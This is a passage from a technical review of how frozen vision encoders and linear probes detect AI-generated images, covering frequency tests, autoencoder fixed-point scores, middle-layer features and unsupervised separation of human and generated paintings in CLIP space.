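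Cozzolino and colleagues resized the probes' input images to 224 by 224 pixels. A grid of that size can't represent waves shorter than two of its pixels, or about 4.6 pixels in a 512-pixel photograph (0.22 cycles per pixel). Most of the detail above that frequency therefore never reaches the encoder, and this alone would make the curves level off near 0.25. The swap shows that low frequencies matter most among those that reach the encoder. If the encoder received full-size pictures, the probes might also detect finer traces.

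The spectra in the paper show that a photograph and its regenerated version differ most at low frequencies, so swapping the low band transfers most of the difference between them. The swap therefore does not show that the encoder is especially sensitive to low frequencies. Comparing its sensitivity across bands would require changes of equal size in each band.

Other work also finds differences outside the highest frequencies. *Frequency-Domain AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) describes FIRE, a detector whose developers reported that diffusion models often fail to reproduce the middle frequencies of photographs. FIRE uses that failure to identify generated images.

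### Scene layout as another reading of the low frequencies

Low frequencies also carry the layout of a scene, which a generator can get wrong. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025, *Rethinking Cross-Generator Image Forgery Detection through DINOv3*) think DINOv3's features reveal these errors. They tested a frozen DINOv3 on images from ten commercial generators, with about 73% accuracy. When they kept only low frequencies, accuracy recovered as they raised the cutoff, but it stayed low when they kept only high frequencies. The gap was 16.2 percentage points at the highest cutoff they tried.

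Huang and colleagues then replaced half of the images' patches with their average colour, which lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Shuffling patches within small neighbourhoods lowered it by 5.6 points on average and by 11.1 points for one generator. When they removed the high frequencies and shuffled all the patches, accuracy fell almost to chance. They conclude that the useful signal is the coherence of the whole scene, and suggest that errors in perspective, lighting and layout persist across diffusion models.

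Photographs regenerated at $k=0.4T$ keep the perspective, lighting and layout of the original, yet the probe gives many of them high scores. An image can therefore score high without scene errors. Such errors may still contribute to the scores of ordinary generated images, which have no original photograph to keep their layout correct.

The shuffling result may also have a simpler explanation. Pictures with their patches out of order, like pictures reduced to their edges, are unlike almost anything in DINOv3's training data, so their features may change in many ways at once and no longer suit the classifier. The frequency test by Cozzolino and colleagues is cleaner because their hybrids still look like ordinary photographs. However, they describe the cues inconsistently. They call them non-semantic in the abstract, but at one point in the conclusion they attribute the decision to "high-level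 scene inconsistencies", which is closer to what Huang and colleagues propose.

### Less variation in the latents

Cozzolino and colleagues also looked for a statistical difference between photographs and their regenerated versions. They measured the number of directions in which the latents vary, before the decoder turns them into pixels.

They cut the latents into square blocks, with sides from 1 to 16 cells, and computed the covariance matrix of all blocks of one size. The eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_D$ of this matrix give the variance along $D$ perpendicular directions. Dividing each by their sum gives its share of the total, $p_j$. The effective dimensionality is

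$$\mathrm{ED} = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_{j=1}^{D} p_j \ln p_j\Bigr).$$

This equals $D$ if all directions have equal variance and 1 if all the variance lies along a single direction. For four directions with 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of the variance, it is about 2.6.

For both versions of Stable Diffusion, effective dimensionality fell as the photographs were taken further towards noise before regeneration. It was lowest at about $k=0.75T$ and then partly recovered. Cozzolino and colleagues attribute the recovery to the larger changes in content when photographs are taken that far. They take the fall in dimensionality, along with a fall in the average variance of the latents, as evidence that the model concentrates its output in fewer directions than real images occupy.

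This is a plausible description of what generated images have in common, but there is no evidence yet that the probe detects it. The score and the effective dimensionality both change with $k$, but so would any other quantity that diffusion steps affect. Effective dimensionality is also measured across 1,000 images together, whereas the probe scores one image at a time. One test would be to restore the lost variance in the latents, decode them and see whether the scores fall.

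### Whether the probe responds to inversion error

*Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (2026) points out that regenerating a photograph by diffusion starts with inversion (encoding the photograph and adding noise), while generating an image involves only denoising and decoding. Differences between a photograph and its regenerated version may therefore come from the inversion.

If inversion were exact, denoising would return the photograph's own latent, however deep the inversion went. The decoder would then produce an autoencoder copy, which the probe usually classifies as real. A regenerated photograph differs from such a copy only because the 50 steps are too coarse to recover the latent exactly.

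Cozzolino and colleagues reply that the probe was never trained on regenerated images, so it is unlikely to respond to artifacts specific to inversion. This is a good argument, because the probe learned its direction from ordinary Stable Diffusion images, and there is no particular reason random errors would move photographs along it. But the diffusion model's own errors could well do so, because they tend to replace what is in the photograph with what the model predicts. *DIRE for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (2023) had already detected generated images using a related fact, that a diffusion model reconstructs them more accurately than real ones.

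Inversion could still have a side effect that happens to resemble generation. In *There and Back Again*, Staniszewski, Kuciński and Deja (2024) describe one that could be relevant. They generated images from known noise, inverted them and compared the recovered noise with the original. The recovered noise varied too little, especially in smooth areas such as the sky. For a large version of Stable Diffusion, the recovered noise had a standard deviation of 0.87 in smooth areas and 0.96 elsewhere, instead of 1.

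In smooth areas, most of the error arose in the first tenth of the inversion steps. Every regenerated photograph goes through some of those steps, including the shallow versions whose scores already rise. The loss of variation that Cozzolino and colleagues found in the latents may therefore come partly from inversion rather than from a general tendency of diffusion models. This is a conjecture, because Staniszewski and colleagues studied the noise, not the regenerated latents.

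Their remedy, which replaces the first few inversion steps with random noise of the right strength, could be used to test this. For the same large model, replacing 2% of the steps left the average pixel error at 0.03. Replacing 4% raised the error to 0.04 but brought the correlations in the recovered noise close to those of random noise. If photographs regenerated this way still scored high at the same depths, errors in the first steps would not be the cause.

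Nobody seems to have run this test or published a replication of the experiment or a reply to it. The existing results come from two closely related generators, one of which also supplied the probe's training images. Cozzolino and colleagues leave GANs and models that diffuse pixels directly for later work. They acknowledge that they have no complete mathematical description of the trace. No formula predicts its strength at each frequency from a diffusion model's design or explains why different models should share it.

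### Generators newer than the encoders

The same paper tests whether linear probes trained on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 work on other generators. Cozzolino and colleagues trained them on 162,000 generated images and as many photographs from the version of GenImage that Grommelt and colleagues had corrected for bias. This training set is much larger than the one in which both compression and size were equal, so its generated images and photographs probably still differ somewhat in size.

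The test used images from ten generators and photographs from the RAISE collection. Two of the generators differ substantially from Stable Diffusion. PixelDiT, from November 2025, has no autoencoder and applies diffusion directly to pixels. Scale-RAE, from January 2026, replaces the usual autoencoder with one built on the features of a pretrained vision model. The table gives the average AUC over all ten generators and the separate AUCs for these two, the generator used in training, and Adobe Firefly, which was the hardest for most of the encoders.

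| Frozen encoder | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | PixelDiT | Scale-RAE | Firefly | Mean of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 0.896 | 0.836 | 0.916 | 0.895 | 0.849 |
| MetaCLIP | 0.974 | 0.951 | 0.970 | 0.851 | 0.926 |
| MetaCLIP 2 | 0.989 | 0.968 | 0.995 | 0.929 | 0.969 |
| DINOv3 ViT-B | 0.860 | 0.973 | 0.963 | 0.732 | 0.896 |
| DINOv3 ViT-L | 0.979 | 0.989 | 0.999 | 0.769 | 0.941 |
| DINOv3 ViT-7B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.922 | 0.988 |

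The PixelDiT results show that the probes don't depend on traces of Stable Diffusion's decoder, since PixelDiT has no decoder of that kind. This agrees with the low scores of autoencoder copies.

The high values may not be due to diffusion alone. The probe on the smallest DINOv3 network in the table separates PixelDiT and Scale-RAE images from real ones better than it separates images from the generator it was trained on, which is odd if it has learned only a trace of generation. The RAISE photographs also come from a single collection, and because they are very large, shrinking them to 224 pixels could change them more than it changes the generated images. The regenerated photographs avoid both problems because each is compared with its own original.

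In this test, the largest DINOv3 encoder averaged 0.995 when adapted with LoRA, slightly above the frozen version. Zhou and colleagues found that LoRA lowered accuracy on Chameleon, but the two findings are compatible because the Chameleon results are accuracies at a fixed threshold on pictures from the web.

DINOv3 came out in August 2025, before either of the two new generators, so it can't have learned what their images look like. CLIP likewise predates the early diffusion models. But Zhou and colleagues propose more broadly that encoders pretrained on web images without captions learn low-level regularities common to generated images. An encoder could have learned these from older diffusion models' images, and they would help it detect PixelDiT's images if those images share them.

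Exposure can't be the whole explanation, because results also differ within the DINOv3 family. Its networks presumably learned from much the same pictures, yet their average AUC ranges from 0.896 for ViT-B to 0.988 for ViT-7B, so size or training method must account for the difference. The 2023 MetaCLIP also does better on average than DINOv3 ViT-B, although it is two years older.

The regenerated photographs show more about what the probe responds to than about how the encoder came to represent it. They do make one form of exposure to generated images less important, since a regenerated COCO photograph still looks like an ordinary snapshot and lacks the polish that an encoder might associate with the words "AI generated". Running the same experiment on the DINOv3 network pretrained on satellite images, or on an encoder trained only on ImageNet, would test whether any such exposure is necessary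 for detecting this trace. If a probe's score on such an encoder also rose with $k$, exposure would not be necessary.

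## Photographs passed through the autoencoder alone, layer by layer

Regenerated photographs are affected by both the diffusion steps and the decoder. Passing a photograph through the autoencoder alone isolates the decoder's effect on a vision encoder's features. Probes on the final layer can hardly distinguish a photograph from its autoencoder copy, but classifiers that use the middle layers can detect almost every copy.

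### Copies that pass for photographs

Zhou and colleagues tested their linear probes on copies of photographs made with the autoencoders of three Stable Diffusion models. The table gives the share of copies that each probe flagged as generated.

| Detector | SDXL autoencoder (%) | SD 2 autoencoder (%) | SD 3.5 autoencoder (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 probe | 3.0 | 7.9 | 0.4 |
| MetaCLIP 2 probe | 5.7 | 7.4 | 3.7 |
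| SigLIP 2 probe | 7.1 | 7.9 | 1.7 |
| Perception Encoder probe | 6.6 | 17.0 | 2.4 |
| DDA | 94.9 | 99.7 | 68.2 |

Any probe wrongly flags a few ordinary photographs, so the lowest rates probably reflect no detection. DDA is a detector adapted from DINOv2 using autoencoder copies as training examples. Its high rates show that the copies' pixels do differ consistently from those of photographs.

Cozzolino and colleagues' DINOv3 probe also classified almost all autoencoder copies as real. They explain that the autoencoder leaves its traces mostly at high frequencies, while the probe depends mainly on lower ones. This does not settle whether the encoder's features lack information about the decoder or contain it in a form the probe doesn't use.

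### How far copying moves the features

Pandey approached this question without training a classifier. An image generated by a decoder is already close to something the decoder can produce, so encoding and decoding it again should change it very little. A photograph did not come from the decoder, so it should change more. A fixed point of a function is a point that the function leaves unchanged, and Pandey treats generated images as near fixed points of their generator's autoencoder.

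Let $R(v)$ be the autoencoder copy of an image $v$, and let $\phi_\ell(v)$ be the encoder's class token at layer $\ell$. The class token is an extra vector that a vision transformer processes alongside the patches and that gathers information about the whole picture. Pandey's score is

$$s_\ell(v) = -\log\bigl(1-\cos(\phi_\ell(v),\,\phi_\ell(R(v)))\bigr).$$

If the copy's class token has a cosine similarity of 0.99 to the original's, the score is about 4.6, using natural logarithms. At a similarity of 0.90, it is about 2.3. A higher score means the features moved less and the image is more likely to be generated.

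Pandey computed the score at every second layer for 400 GenImage photographs and 200 images from each of the benchmark's eight generators. He made the copies with Stable Diffusion 2's autoencoder, using unresized crops of at most 256 by 256 pixels. All three encoders in the table have 24 layers.

| Frozen encoder | AUC at a middle layer | AUC at the final layer |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 ViT-L | 0.78 (layer 16) | 0.52 |
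| DINOv2 ViT-L | 0.68 (layer 14) | 0.38 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.85 (layer 14) | 0.59 |

The AUC falls by 0.26 from the middle to the final layer for both DINOv3 and CLIP, so the drop doesn't depend on whether an encoder learned from captions. GenImage's photographs and generated images have different file formats, but this is unlikely to explain the result, because the AUC for the two DINO models rose by 0.08 when Pandey saved both the images and their copies as JPEGs.

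The scores of individual generators also fit the fixed-point idea. At layer 16 of DINOv3, the AUC was 0.99 for Midjourney and 0.89 for each of the three generators that use Stable Diffusion 1's autoencoder. It was 0.80 for VQDM, which has a different autoencoder. It was 0.68 for GLIDE and 0.63 for ADM, which both generate pixels directly. It was 0.47, slightly below chance, for BigGAN, a GAN with no autoencoder.

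### Blurred photographs as a control

An autoencoder copy is slightly smoother than its original, so a score could reflect that smoothness rather than a trace of the decoder. Pandey therefore blurred each photograph until its peak signal-to-noise ratio relative to the original matched that of its autoencoder copy. The blurred photograph has lost about as much detail as the copy but has never been through a decoder.

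A score based only on pixel differences failed this test because it ranked blurred photographs above the originals, as if they were generated, with an AUC of 0.98. The average movement of DINOv3's patch features at layer 2 did almost as badly, with an AUC of 0.94. At layer 16, the class token gave blurred photographs lower scores than the originals, with an AUC of 0.31, but still separated autoencoder copies from the originals almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99.

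CLIP's middle layers are less specific. Using its class token, blurred photographs scored as more generated than the originals, with an AUC of 0.83 at layer 12 and 0.73 at layer 14. The AUC was near chance only from layer 16 onward. Part of CLIP's higher score in the table above therefore comes from smoothness. A difference between generated and real images in CLIP's middle layers may reflect sharpness more than generation itself.

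### Missing from the features or unused by the probe

The fixed-point score measures how far the whole class token moves, so it can miss a small but consistent change among larger ones. A trained classifier can detect such a change. Pandey trained two versions of his Déjà VAE-I detector on 5,000 photographs and their copies, one on DINOv3's final layer and one on six layers from 8 to 18.

He then copied 1,000 other photographs with the same autoencoder and gave the copies to these two classifiers and four others. At the thresholds he used, the classifiers flagged 4–5% of the original photographs.

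| Examples of the generated class in training | DINOv3 layers used | Copies flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 162,000 Stable Diffusion 1.4 images (SimLBR) | final | 24.9 |
| 10,000 Stable Diffusion 1.4 images (SimLBR, retrained) | final | 20.1 |
| 10,000 Stable Diffusion 1.4 images (plain classifier) | final | 15.2 |
| Copies made after resizing the photographs | final | 32.0 |
| Copies made at the original resolution | final | 50.1 |
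| Copies made at the original resolution | 8 to 18 | 97.6 |

The final layer contains some information about the decoder, because a classifier trained on copies flags half of them, and without that information it could not flag copies more often than originals. The classifiers trained on generated images mostly don't use this information, although they could have learned to, since Stable Diffusion 1.4 images also come out of a decoder. A likely reason is that the diffusion steps change the final-layer features more than the decoder does, so a classifier can tell the generated images in its training set from the real ones without using the decoder's trace.

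The choice of training examples may explain only part of the rise to 50.1%. SimLBR resizes each picture to 256 by 256 pixels, whereas the last two classifiers in the table receive an unresized crop. The classifier in the fourth row was also trained on copies but resizes its pictures, and it flagged only 32.0%. Resizing may therefore have weakened the decoder's trace before the picture reached the encoder.

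The last two rows are easier to compare because both classifiers learned from the same photographs and copies and receive the same crops. Switching to the middle layers almost doubled the share of copies flagged, though that classifier also uses six class tokens instead of one, which may have helped.

These classifiers are small three-layer networks, but linear classifiers can also use the middle layers. With thresholds set to flag 5% of photographs, a linear classifier trained on copies detected 85.6% of GenImage's generated images using features from layers 8 to 18, and 73.2% using the final layer. So the middle layers contain an origin direction that separates photographs from images that have been through a decoder.

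### A trace that belongs to one decoder

To test whether all autoencoders leave the same trace, Pandey returned to the fixed-point score and applied it to the Synthbuster benchmark. For each generator, he copied 200 generated images and the 200 matching photographs with each of eight autoencoders. He set the threshold to flag 5% of the photographs.

The table compares each generator's own decoder with a nearly identical version of it. Stable Diffusion 2's decoder is a further-trained version of the one in Stable Diffusion 1.3 and 1.4, so these two are compared with each other. For SDXL, the comparison is between the decoders from the two official versions of its autoencoder. Pandey either shrank or cropped the photographs to match, as in his other Synthbuster tests.

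| Generator | Own decoder, photographs shrunk (%) | Near-identical decoder, photographs shrunk (%) | Own decoder, photographs cropped (%) | Near-identical decoder, photographs cropped (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.3 | 99.5 | 21.0 | 100.0 | 16.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 99.0 | 26.0 | 100.0 | 16.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 95.0 | 16.0 | 94.5 | 42.0 |
| SDXL | 100.0 | 7.0 | 100.0 | 30.5 |

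The SDXL result is less secure than the others because Pandey chose the autoencoder version after seeing the first one fail. Before the test, he predicted that the SDXL autoencoder in his collection would detect the SDXL images, but it detected only 7.0% of them. He then found the second version, whose weights differ only slightly, and it detected all of them.

A high detection rate alone does not show which decoder a generator uses. With cropped photographs and SDXL's older autoencoder, the probe detected 81.0% of Stable Diffusion 2's images, although the two models have different autoencoders. The generator's own decoder still gave the highest detection rate in all four cases.

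The method found no clear match for several other generators. With OpenAI's released decoder, it detected 34.5% of DALL-E 3's images when the photographs were shrunk, hardly more than with two unrelated autoencoders. That decoder adds noise at each of its two steps, so it can't reproduce an image exactly even if it is the one DALL-E 3 uses. The method detected no more than 8.5% of Adobe Firefly's images with any autoencoder.

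Generated images can therefore differ from photographs in at least two ways. One difference, which final-layer probes learn from Stable Diffusion 1.4 images, also appears in images from many other generators, including PixelDiT, which has no autoencoder. Another, which the fixed-point score measures, comes from a particular decoder and nearly disappears when that decoder changes slightly.

Classifiers trained on copies don't isolate the decoder's trace as well. Pandey's classifier on the middle layers detected 93.7% of DALL-E 2's images when the photographs were shrunk, although DALL-E 2 has no autoencoder. But the decoder does affect such classifiers. When Pandey retrained the classifier on copies from Stable Diffusion 1's decoder, it detected about 5 percentage points more of the images from Stable Diffusion 1.3 and 1.4 and about 2 points fewer from Stable Diffusion 2.

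### What resizing and blur remove

Mild processing weakens the trace in the middle layers. When Pandey slightly blurred GenImage's generated images, the share detected by the classifier on layers 8 to 18 fell from 87.9% to 61.1%. The share fell from 79.5% to 64.0% for the version on the final layer, and only from 85.8% to 77.7% for SimLBR. Blur also shifts an image's fixed-point score in the direction that indicates a real image, as the control with blurred photographs had shown.

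In another test, Pandey shrank both real and generated images to three quarters of their width and height, saved them as JPEGs of quality 75, and set new thresholds using the processed photographs. The detection rate for generated images fell by 22.5 percentage points with the classifier on the middle layers and by 14.5 points with the one on the final layer. With JPEG compression alone, it fell by 9.7 points with the middle layers and 15.0 with the final layer. The final layer is therefore less sensitive than the middle layers to resizing and blur, but not to JPEG compression.

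Chameleon's web images show a similar pattern. Images whose sides aren't multiples of 8 pixels have almost certainly been resized after generation. The classifier on the middle layers detected 28.5% of these and 51.1% of the images that look untouched. The classifier on the final layer detected 61.6% and 57.5%, respectively.

The resizing that an encoder requires can have the same effect. When Pandey resized images to 256 by 256 pixels before copying them, the AUC of DINOv3's fixed-point score fell from 0.99 to 0.73 for Midjourney's 1,024-pixel images. It fell by at most 0.03 for the 512-pixel images from the Stable Diffusion generators. The strength of the decoder's trace in an experiment on units may therefore depend on the generator's output size.

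### The middle blocks of CLIP

Work on detectors also points to CLIP's middle layers, although most of these detectors have more trained parts than a linear probe. In *Leveraging Representations from Intermediate Encoder-blocks for Synthetic Image Detection*, Koutlis and Papadopoulos (2024) took the class token from every block of a frozen CLIP network and trained a small network to transform the tokens and weight each feature at each block. They trained it on ProGAN images from only four object categories. Its average accuracy on 20 test sets was 10.6 points higher than that of Ojha and colleagues' final-layer probe, which averaged 80.9%.

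Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Layer Consistency Matters*, looked at how the class token changes from one block to the next. If $f^{(k)}$ is the class token after block $k$, they compute

$$d^{(k)} = f^{(k+1)} - f^{(k)}.$$

They report larger changes in the middle of the network for generated images than for real ones. In t-SNE plots of these differences, real and generated images overlap at the first two blocks and at the last two, but separate more clearly between blocks 10 and 11 and between blocks 14 and 15. Their detector learns which run of consecutive blocks to use, then passes both the class tokens and their differences to a trained transformer block.

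The table gives their comparison on 16 of the test sets that Ojha and colleagues used.

| Detector on frozen CLIP | Mean accuracy (%) | Mean average precision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Final-layer probe of Ojha and colleagues | 85.8 | 96.1 |
| All blocks, Koutlis and Papadopoulos | 93.2 | 98.8 |
| Middle blocks and their differences, Yang and colleagues | 96.9 | 99.5 |

The two newer detectors beat the final-layer probe by 7 and 11 points in accuracy but by only about 3 in average precision. The final-layer probe already ranks most of these images correctly, so much of the newer detectors' advantage comes from a threshold that suits more generators.

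Both detectors add trained networks, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain comes from the choice of layers. *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP* (2026) cites earlier work in which features from middle layers did better than those from early or late layers on unfamiliar data, particularly with few training images. But the nearest-neighbour classifier of Ojha and colleagues did about as well at CLIP's final layer as at the middle ones. Generated images seem easier to detect at the middle layers, but they also differ from real ones at the final layer.

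Yang and colleagues suggest that generators reproduce fine textures and overall meaning well but fail to join textures into the consistent structures that a network's middle layers represent. As support, they show maps of the regions that most affect the features. For generated images, the focus in these maps moves abruptly between foreground and background. The maps are only examples, and the explanation remains a hypothesis. Traces left by an autoencoder's decoder can't be the whole explanation either, because seven of the 16 test sets come from GANs, which have no such autoencoder.

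### Patches, class token and registers in DINOv3

Features also differ within a layer. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, DINOv3 produces 196 patch tokens, one for each 16-by-16-pixel square, plus a class token and four register tokens. Registers are extra vectors that belong to no patch and store information about the whole image. Huang and colleagues compared these token types from the final block by training linear classifiers on 1,000 real and 1,000 generated images.

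| Final-block tokens | Accuracy (%) | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 196 patch tokens | 74.0 | 0.813 |
| Class token | 70.5 | 0.806 |
| Four register tokens | 68.3 | 0.770 |
| All 201 tokens | 73.6 | 0.810 |

They conclude that the information is spread across the patches rather than concentrated in the class token. But the patches and the class token have almost equal AUCs, so this experiment gives little reason to prefer one over the other.

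The three types of token did respond differently when the images were altered. Huang and colleagues classified each image by whether its features were closer to the average for real or for generated images. Shuffling the patches lowered accuracy by 6.2 percentage points for patch tokens but raised it by 2.4 points for the class token and 4.7 for the registers. Removing the low frequencies lowered accuracy for all three, by between 22 and 31 points. The patch tokens evidently depend more on the arrangement of the scene than the class token and registers do.

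Huang and colleagues then ranked the patch positions by how well each separates the two classes. For position $i$, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ in each class, the score is

$$F_i = \frac{(\mu_{\text{real},i}-\mu_{\text{generated},i})^2}{\sigma_{\text{real},i}^2+\sigma_{\text{generated},i}^2}.$$

A linear classifier on the average of the ten best positions was 87.5% accurate on ten commercial generators, so a few patches can be enough for good detection. But the ranking selects fixed positions in the frame, and it used real images from a single LSUN category, such as cars. Some positions may rank highly because of where the subject usually appears in those photographs.

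### Units in the middle layers

We can infer little about units in the middle layers from a final-layer probe that classifies autoencoder copies as photographs. Pandey's classifier flagged 97.6% of copies when it used the middle layers, so at least some combination of their coordinates differs consistently between photographs and copies. The difference could be large in a few units or small in many. He also measured only class tokens, and a unit's activation at the patches may behave differently.

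Researchers could directly measure the autoencoder's effect on a unit by comparing the unit's activation on photographs and on their autoencoder copies. The copies would have to come from the same decoder as the generated images in the main experiment, since a slightly different version can leave a different trace. Measuring the unit's activation on blurred photographs would show whether it is responding only to lost detail. The autoencoder copies would not show any effect of the diffusion steps, so researchers would also need photographs regenerated through diffusion.

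## Human and generated paintings that separate without a trained classifier

A probe learns an origin direction from training images labeled as real or generated. In *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space*, Asperti (2026) instead combined CLIP's features for human paintings and generated imitations, without labels, and found the directions along which the combined features varied most. The first two of these directions largely separated the two groups.

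### Why a leading component says more than a probe

Asperti used principal component analysis, which subtracts the average feature vector from every image's features and then finds the direction of greatest variance, called the first principal component or PC1. PC2 is the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to PC1, and each later component is the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The calculation doesn't use labels, and Asperti used them only to colour the points in his plots.

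Let $\delta$ be the vector from the mean features of the human paintings to the mean features of the generated ones. If the groups are equally large, the overall mean lies halfway between the two, so each group's mean is $|\delta|/2$ away from it. Along a direction $v$ of length 1, the variance of the pooled features is

$$\operatorname{Var}(v) = v^{\top} W v + \tfrac{1}{4}(v\cdot\delta)^2,$$

where $W$ is the average covariance within the two groups. Along $\delta$ itself, the difference between the groups therefore adds $|\delta|^2/4$ to the variance.

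A probe can succeed even when this contribution is tiny. Suppose both groups have a standard deviation of 0.01 along some direction and their means lie 0.04 apart. If the scores are normally distributed, a threshold halfway between the means classifies about 98% of images correctly. The total variance along that direction is 0.0005. If subject matter produces a variance of 0.01 along another direction, 20 times as much, the difference in origin will not show up in the leading components.

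A large difference between groups also does not guarantee that the leading component separates them. *Learning Spectral Methods by Transformers* (2025) derives that when the variance within the groups is 1 in every direction, PC1 points exactly along $\delta$ and has variance $1+|\delta|^2/4$. But real features vary much more in some directions than in others. Chang (1983), in *On Using Principal Components before Separating a Mixture*, proved that in such cases the components with the largest variance need not be those that separate the groups.

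Asperti's result therefore suggests that origin is among the larger differences between these paintings in CLIP's features, which the success of probes alone does not show. The size of that difference is unclear because Asperti shows the separation in scatter plots but doesn't report the variance along each component or the accuracy of a threshold. If the group means were two standard deviations apart along PC1, for example, the difference between the groups would account for half of PC1's variance, and a threshold would classify about 84% of the images correctly.

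### The paintings and their imitations

The human works in the main comparison come from a set of 1,521 paintings and drawings at the National Gallery of Art in Washington. Asperti, Tonetti and colleagues selected the set in *Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?* (2025), leaving out modern works. The generated images come from AI-Pastiche, which now has 1,474 imitations of Western painting made by 19 generators from 73 prompts. For the first release, its makers generated more than 20 images per prompt and chose the best by hand for their style and visual appeal, according to *A Critical Assessment of Modern Generative Models' Ability to Replicate Artistic Styles* (2025). Typical generator output might therefore lie elsewhere in the plot.

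The two collections don't match in subject, since 73 prompts can cover only part of what 1,521 museum works show. PC1 may therefore partly reflect differences in content or period.

AI-WikiArt provides a closer match. In *Artificial Intelligence and Misinformation in Art*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025) had a language model describe 39,530 paintings by 128 artists. They gave each description and the artist's name to Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.1-dev and F-Lite, and asked for a picture that closely resembled the artist's work without copying it. Asperti ran the component analysis on about a thousand images from this collection, and human and generated paintings separated again. Broad differences in subject matter are therefore unlikely to explain all of the separation.

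The generators may still have recognisable styles. Fu and colleagues asked six vision-language models whether each imitation was a real painting by the named artist. Three of the models rejected nearly all the FLUX and F-Lite images, while most of the six accepted many more of the Stable Diffusion images. But Asperti's separation persists across the 19 generators in AI-Pastiche, including recent ones such as Imagen 4, Midjourney 7 and FLUX.2, so it does not come from a single generator's style.

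### Greyscale, small and cropped paintings

Asperti altered the paintings to find out what the components respond to, then projected their new features onto the original PC1 and PC2. Converting the paintings to greyscale made the two groups overlap slightly more, but most of the separation remained. The features changed little, with an average cosine similarity to the originals of about 0.90.

He also shrank the images and then enlarged them to 336 by 336 pixels, the input size of this version of CLIP. The table gives the average similarity to the original features and his description of the plots.

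| Reduced to | Similarity, generated | Similarity, human | Separation along PC1 and PC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 × 112 pixels | 0.86 | 0.87 | largely preserved |
| 48 × 48 pixels | 0.72 | 0.67 | weaker, with many generated images still apart |
| 24 × 24 pixels | 0.63 | 0.56 | mostly gone |

An image 112 pixels wide can't represent waves shorter than 6 pixels of CLIP's input, and at 48 pixels the limit is 14. Much of the separation must therefore come from coarser structure, which agrees with the results of the frequency swaps on regenerated photographs. The overlap at 24 pixels is harder to interpret because Asperti kept the original axes, so the groups could still differ along a direction he didn't plot.

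For random crops, Asperti reports the accuracy of a logistic regression trained on all the features. This is an ordinary linear probe trained with labels, so its accuracy doesn't measure how well the crops separate without supervision.

| Side of the crop, as a share of the painting's shorter side | Probe accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 51.6 |
| 20% | 76.3 |
| 40% | 94.3 |

A crop of 40% usually excludes the frame and much of the composition, so the probe doesn't need either to detect generated paintings. Asperti concludes that the signal lies at an intermediate scale, because the smallest crops contain too little of it. But a crop of 10% covers less than 1% of the picture and often shows only a patch of sky or cloth. Enlarging it to CLIP's input size may also blur it heavily. Either problem could make the probe fail even if human and generated paintings differed in every small region.

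### Contrast, gradients and scattering

Asperti then tried to predict each painting's position on PC1 and PC2 from simpler image properties. Colour helped little, since the two collections have similar palettes, but contrast helped more. The standard deviation of brightness within an image averaged 22.6 for generated paintings and 17.2 for human ones. Local contrast averaged 6.8 for generated paintings and 4.6 for human ones. Each gap is slightly more than one standard deviation of the values within a group. If those values are roughly normal, contrast alone would identify the origin of about 70% of the paintings.

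However, these contrast measures correlate only weakly with PC1, at about 0.35. Asperti labels the figures $R^2$, the share of variance that a prediction accounts for, but his text calls them correlations and some are negative. A correlation of 0.35 corresponds to an $R^2$ of about 0.12.

He next used histograms of oriented gradients, which record how strongly brightness changes in each direction within small patches. Last, he tried the scattering transform, which filters an image with small waves of several sizes and orientations, takes the absolute values and averages them. Its second-order coefficients, computed by filtering the absolute values again before averaging, measure how fine structure varies over larger distances. The table gives the best $R^2$ for each approach.

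| Description of the image | PC1 | PC2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient histograms averaged over the picture | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Gradient histograms at every position, linear model | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Gradient histograms at every position, small neural network | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Scattering, linear model | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Scattering, small neural network | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Gradient histograms were useful only when the model had information about their positions in the image. When Asperti shuffled them across the whole image, the network's $R^2$ for PC1 fell from 0.39 to 0.04. Scattering features averaged over the whole image did better than any gradient model, and computing them separately for each region did not improve the result.

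These figures don't show how much of the separation between human and generated paintings each description explains. A painting's position on PC1 also varies within each group, perhaps because portraits and landscapes have different features. A model could therefore reach a high $R^2$ by recognising portraits, without predicting origin. Subtracting the predicted positions from the actual positions and measuring how far apart the two groups still are would settle this.

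Generated paintings had larger scattering coefficients at every scale. Asperti takes the larger second-order coefficients as a sign that generated images have stronger connections between fine and coarse structure. Greater contrast would also make these coefficients larger, because multiplying an image's contrast by 1.3 multiplies all its first- and second-order coefficients by 1.3. He also found that the coefficients' variation across an image, relative to their mean, was about the same in human and generated paintings, as one would expect from a general increase in contrast. Dividing the second-order coefficients by the first-order ones would help distinguish the two explanations.

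He also suggests that CLIP responds to such statistics because its training rewards features that stay stable when an image is altered. This is doubtful, because the only such alteration in CLIP's training was a random crop.

### Changes that are hard to see

Asperti also calculated small changes to individual paintings that would move their features along PC1. None altered a pixel by more than 5% of the full brightness range, and the paintings looked almost the same afterwards. The four examples he tabulates moved by 0.21 to 0.47 in the plane of PC1 and PC2, but the average movement along PC1 for all of AI-Pastiche was only 0.079. When he calculated the changes from scattering features instead of CLIP, the paintings moved about a quarter as far.

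Asperti concludes that CLIP relies on visual evidence that people can hardly perceive. The experiment shows that PC1 is sensitive to faint changes, but such changes can shift a neural network's features in many directions. Asperti reports no comparison with other directions, so PC1 may not be unusually sensitive. The result also doesn't mean that the ordinary difference between human and generated paintings is invisible, since the two collections differ noticeably in contrast.

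### Compression, photography and the choice of mixture

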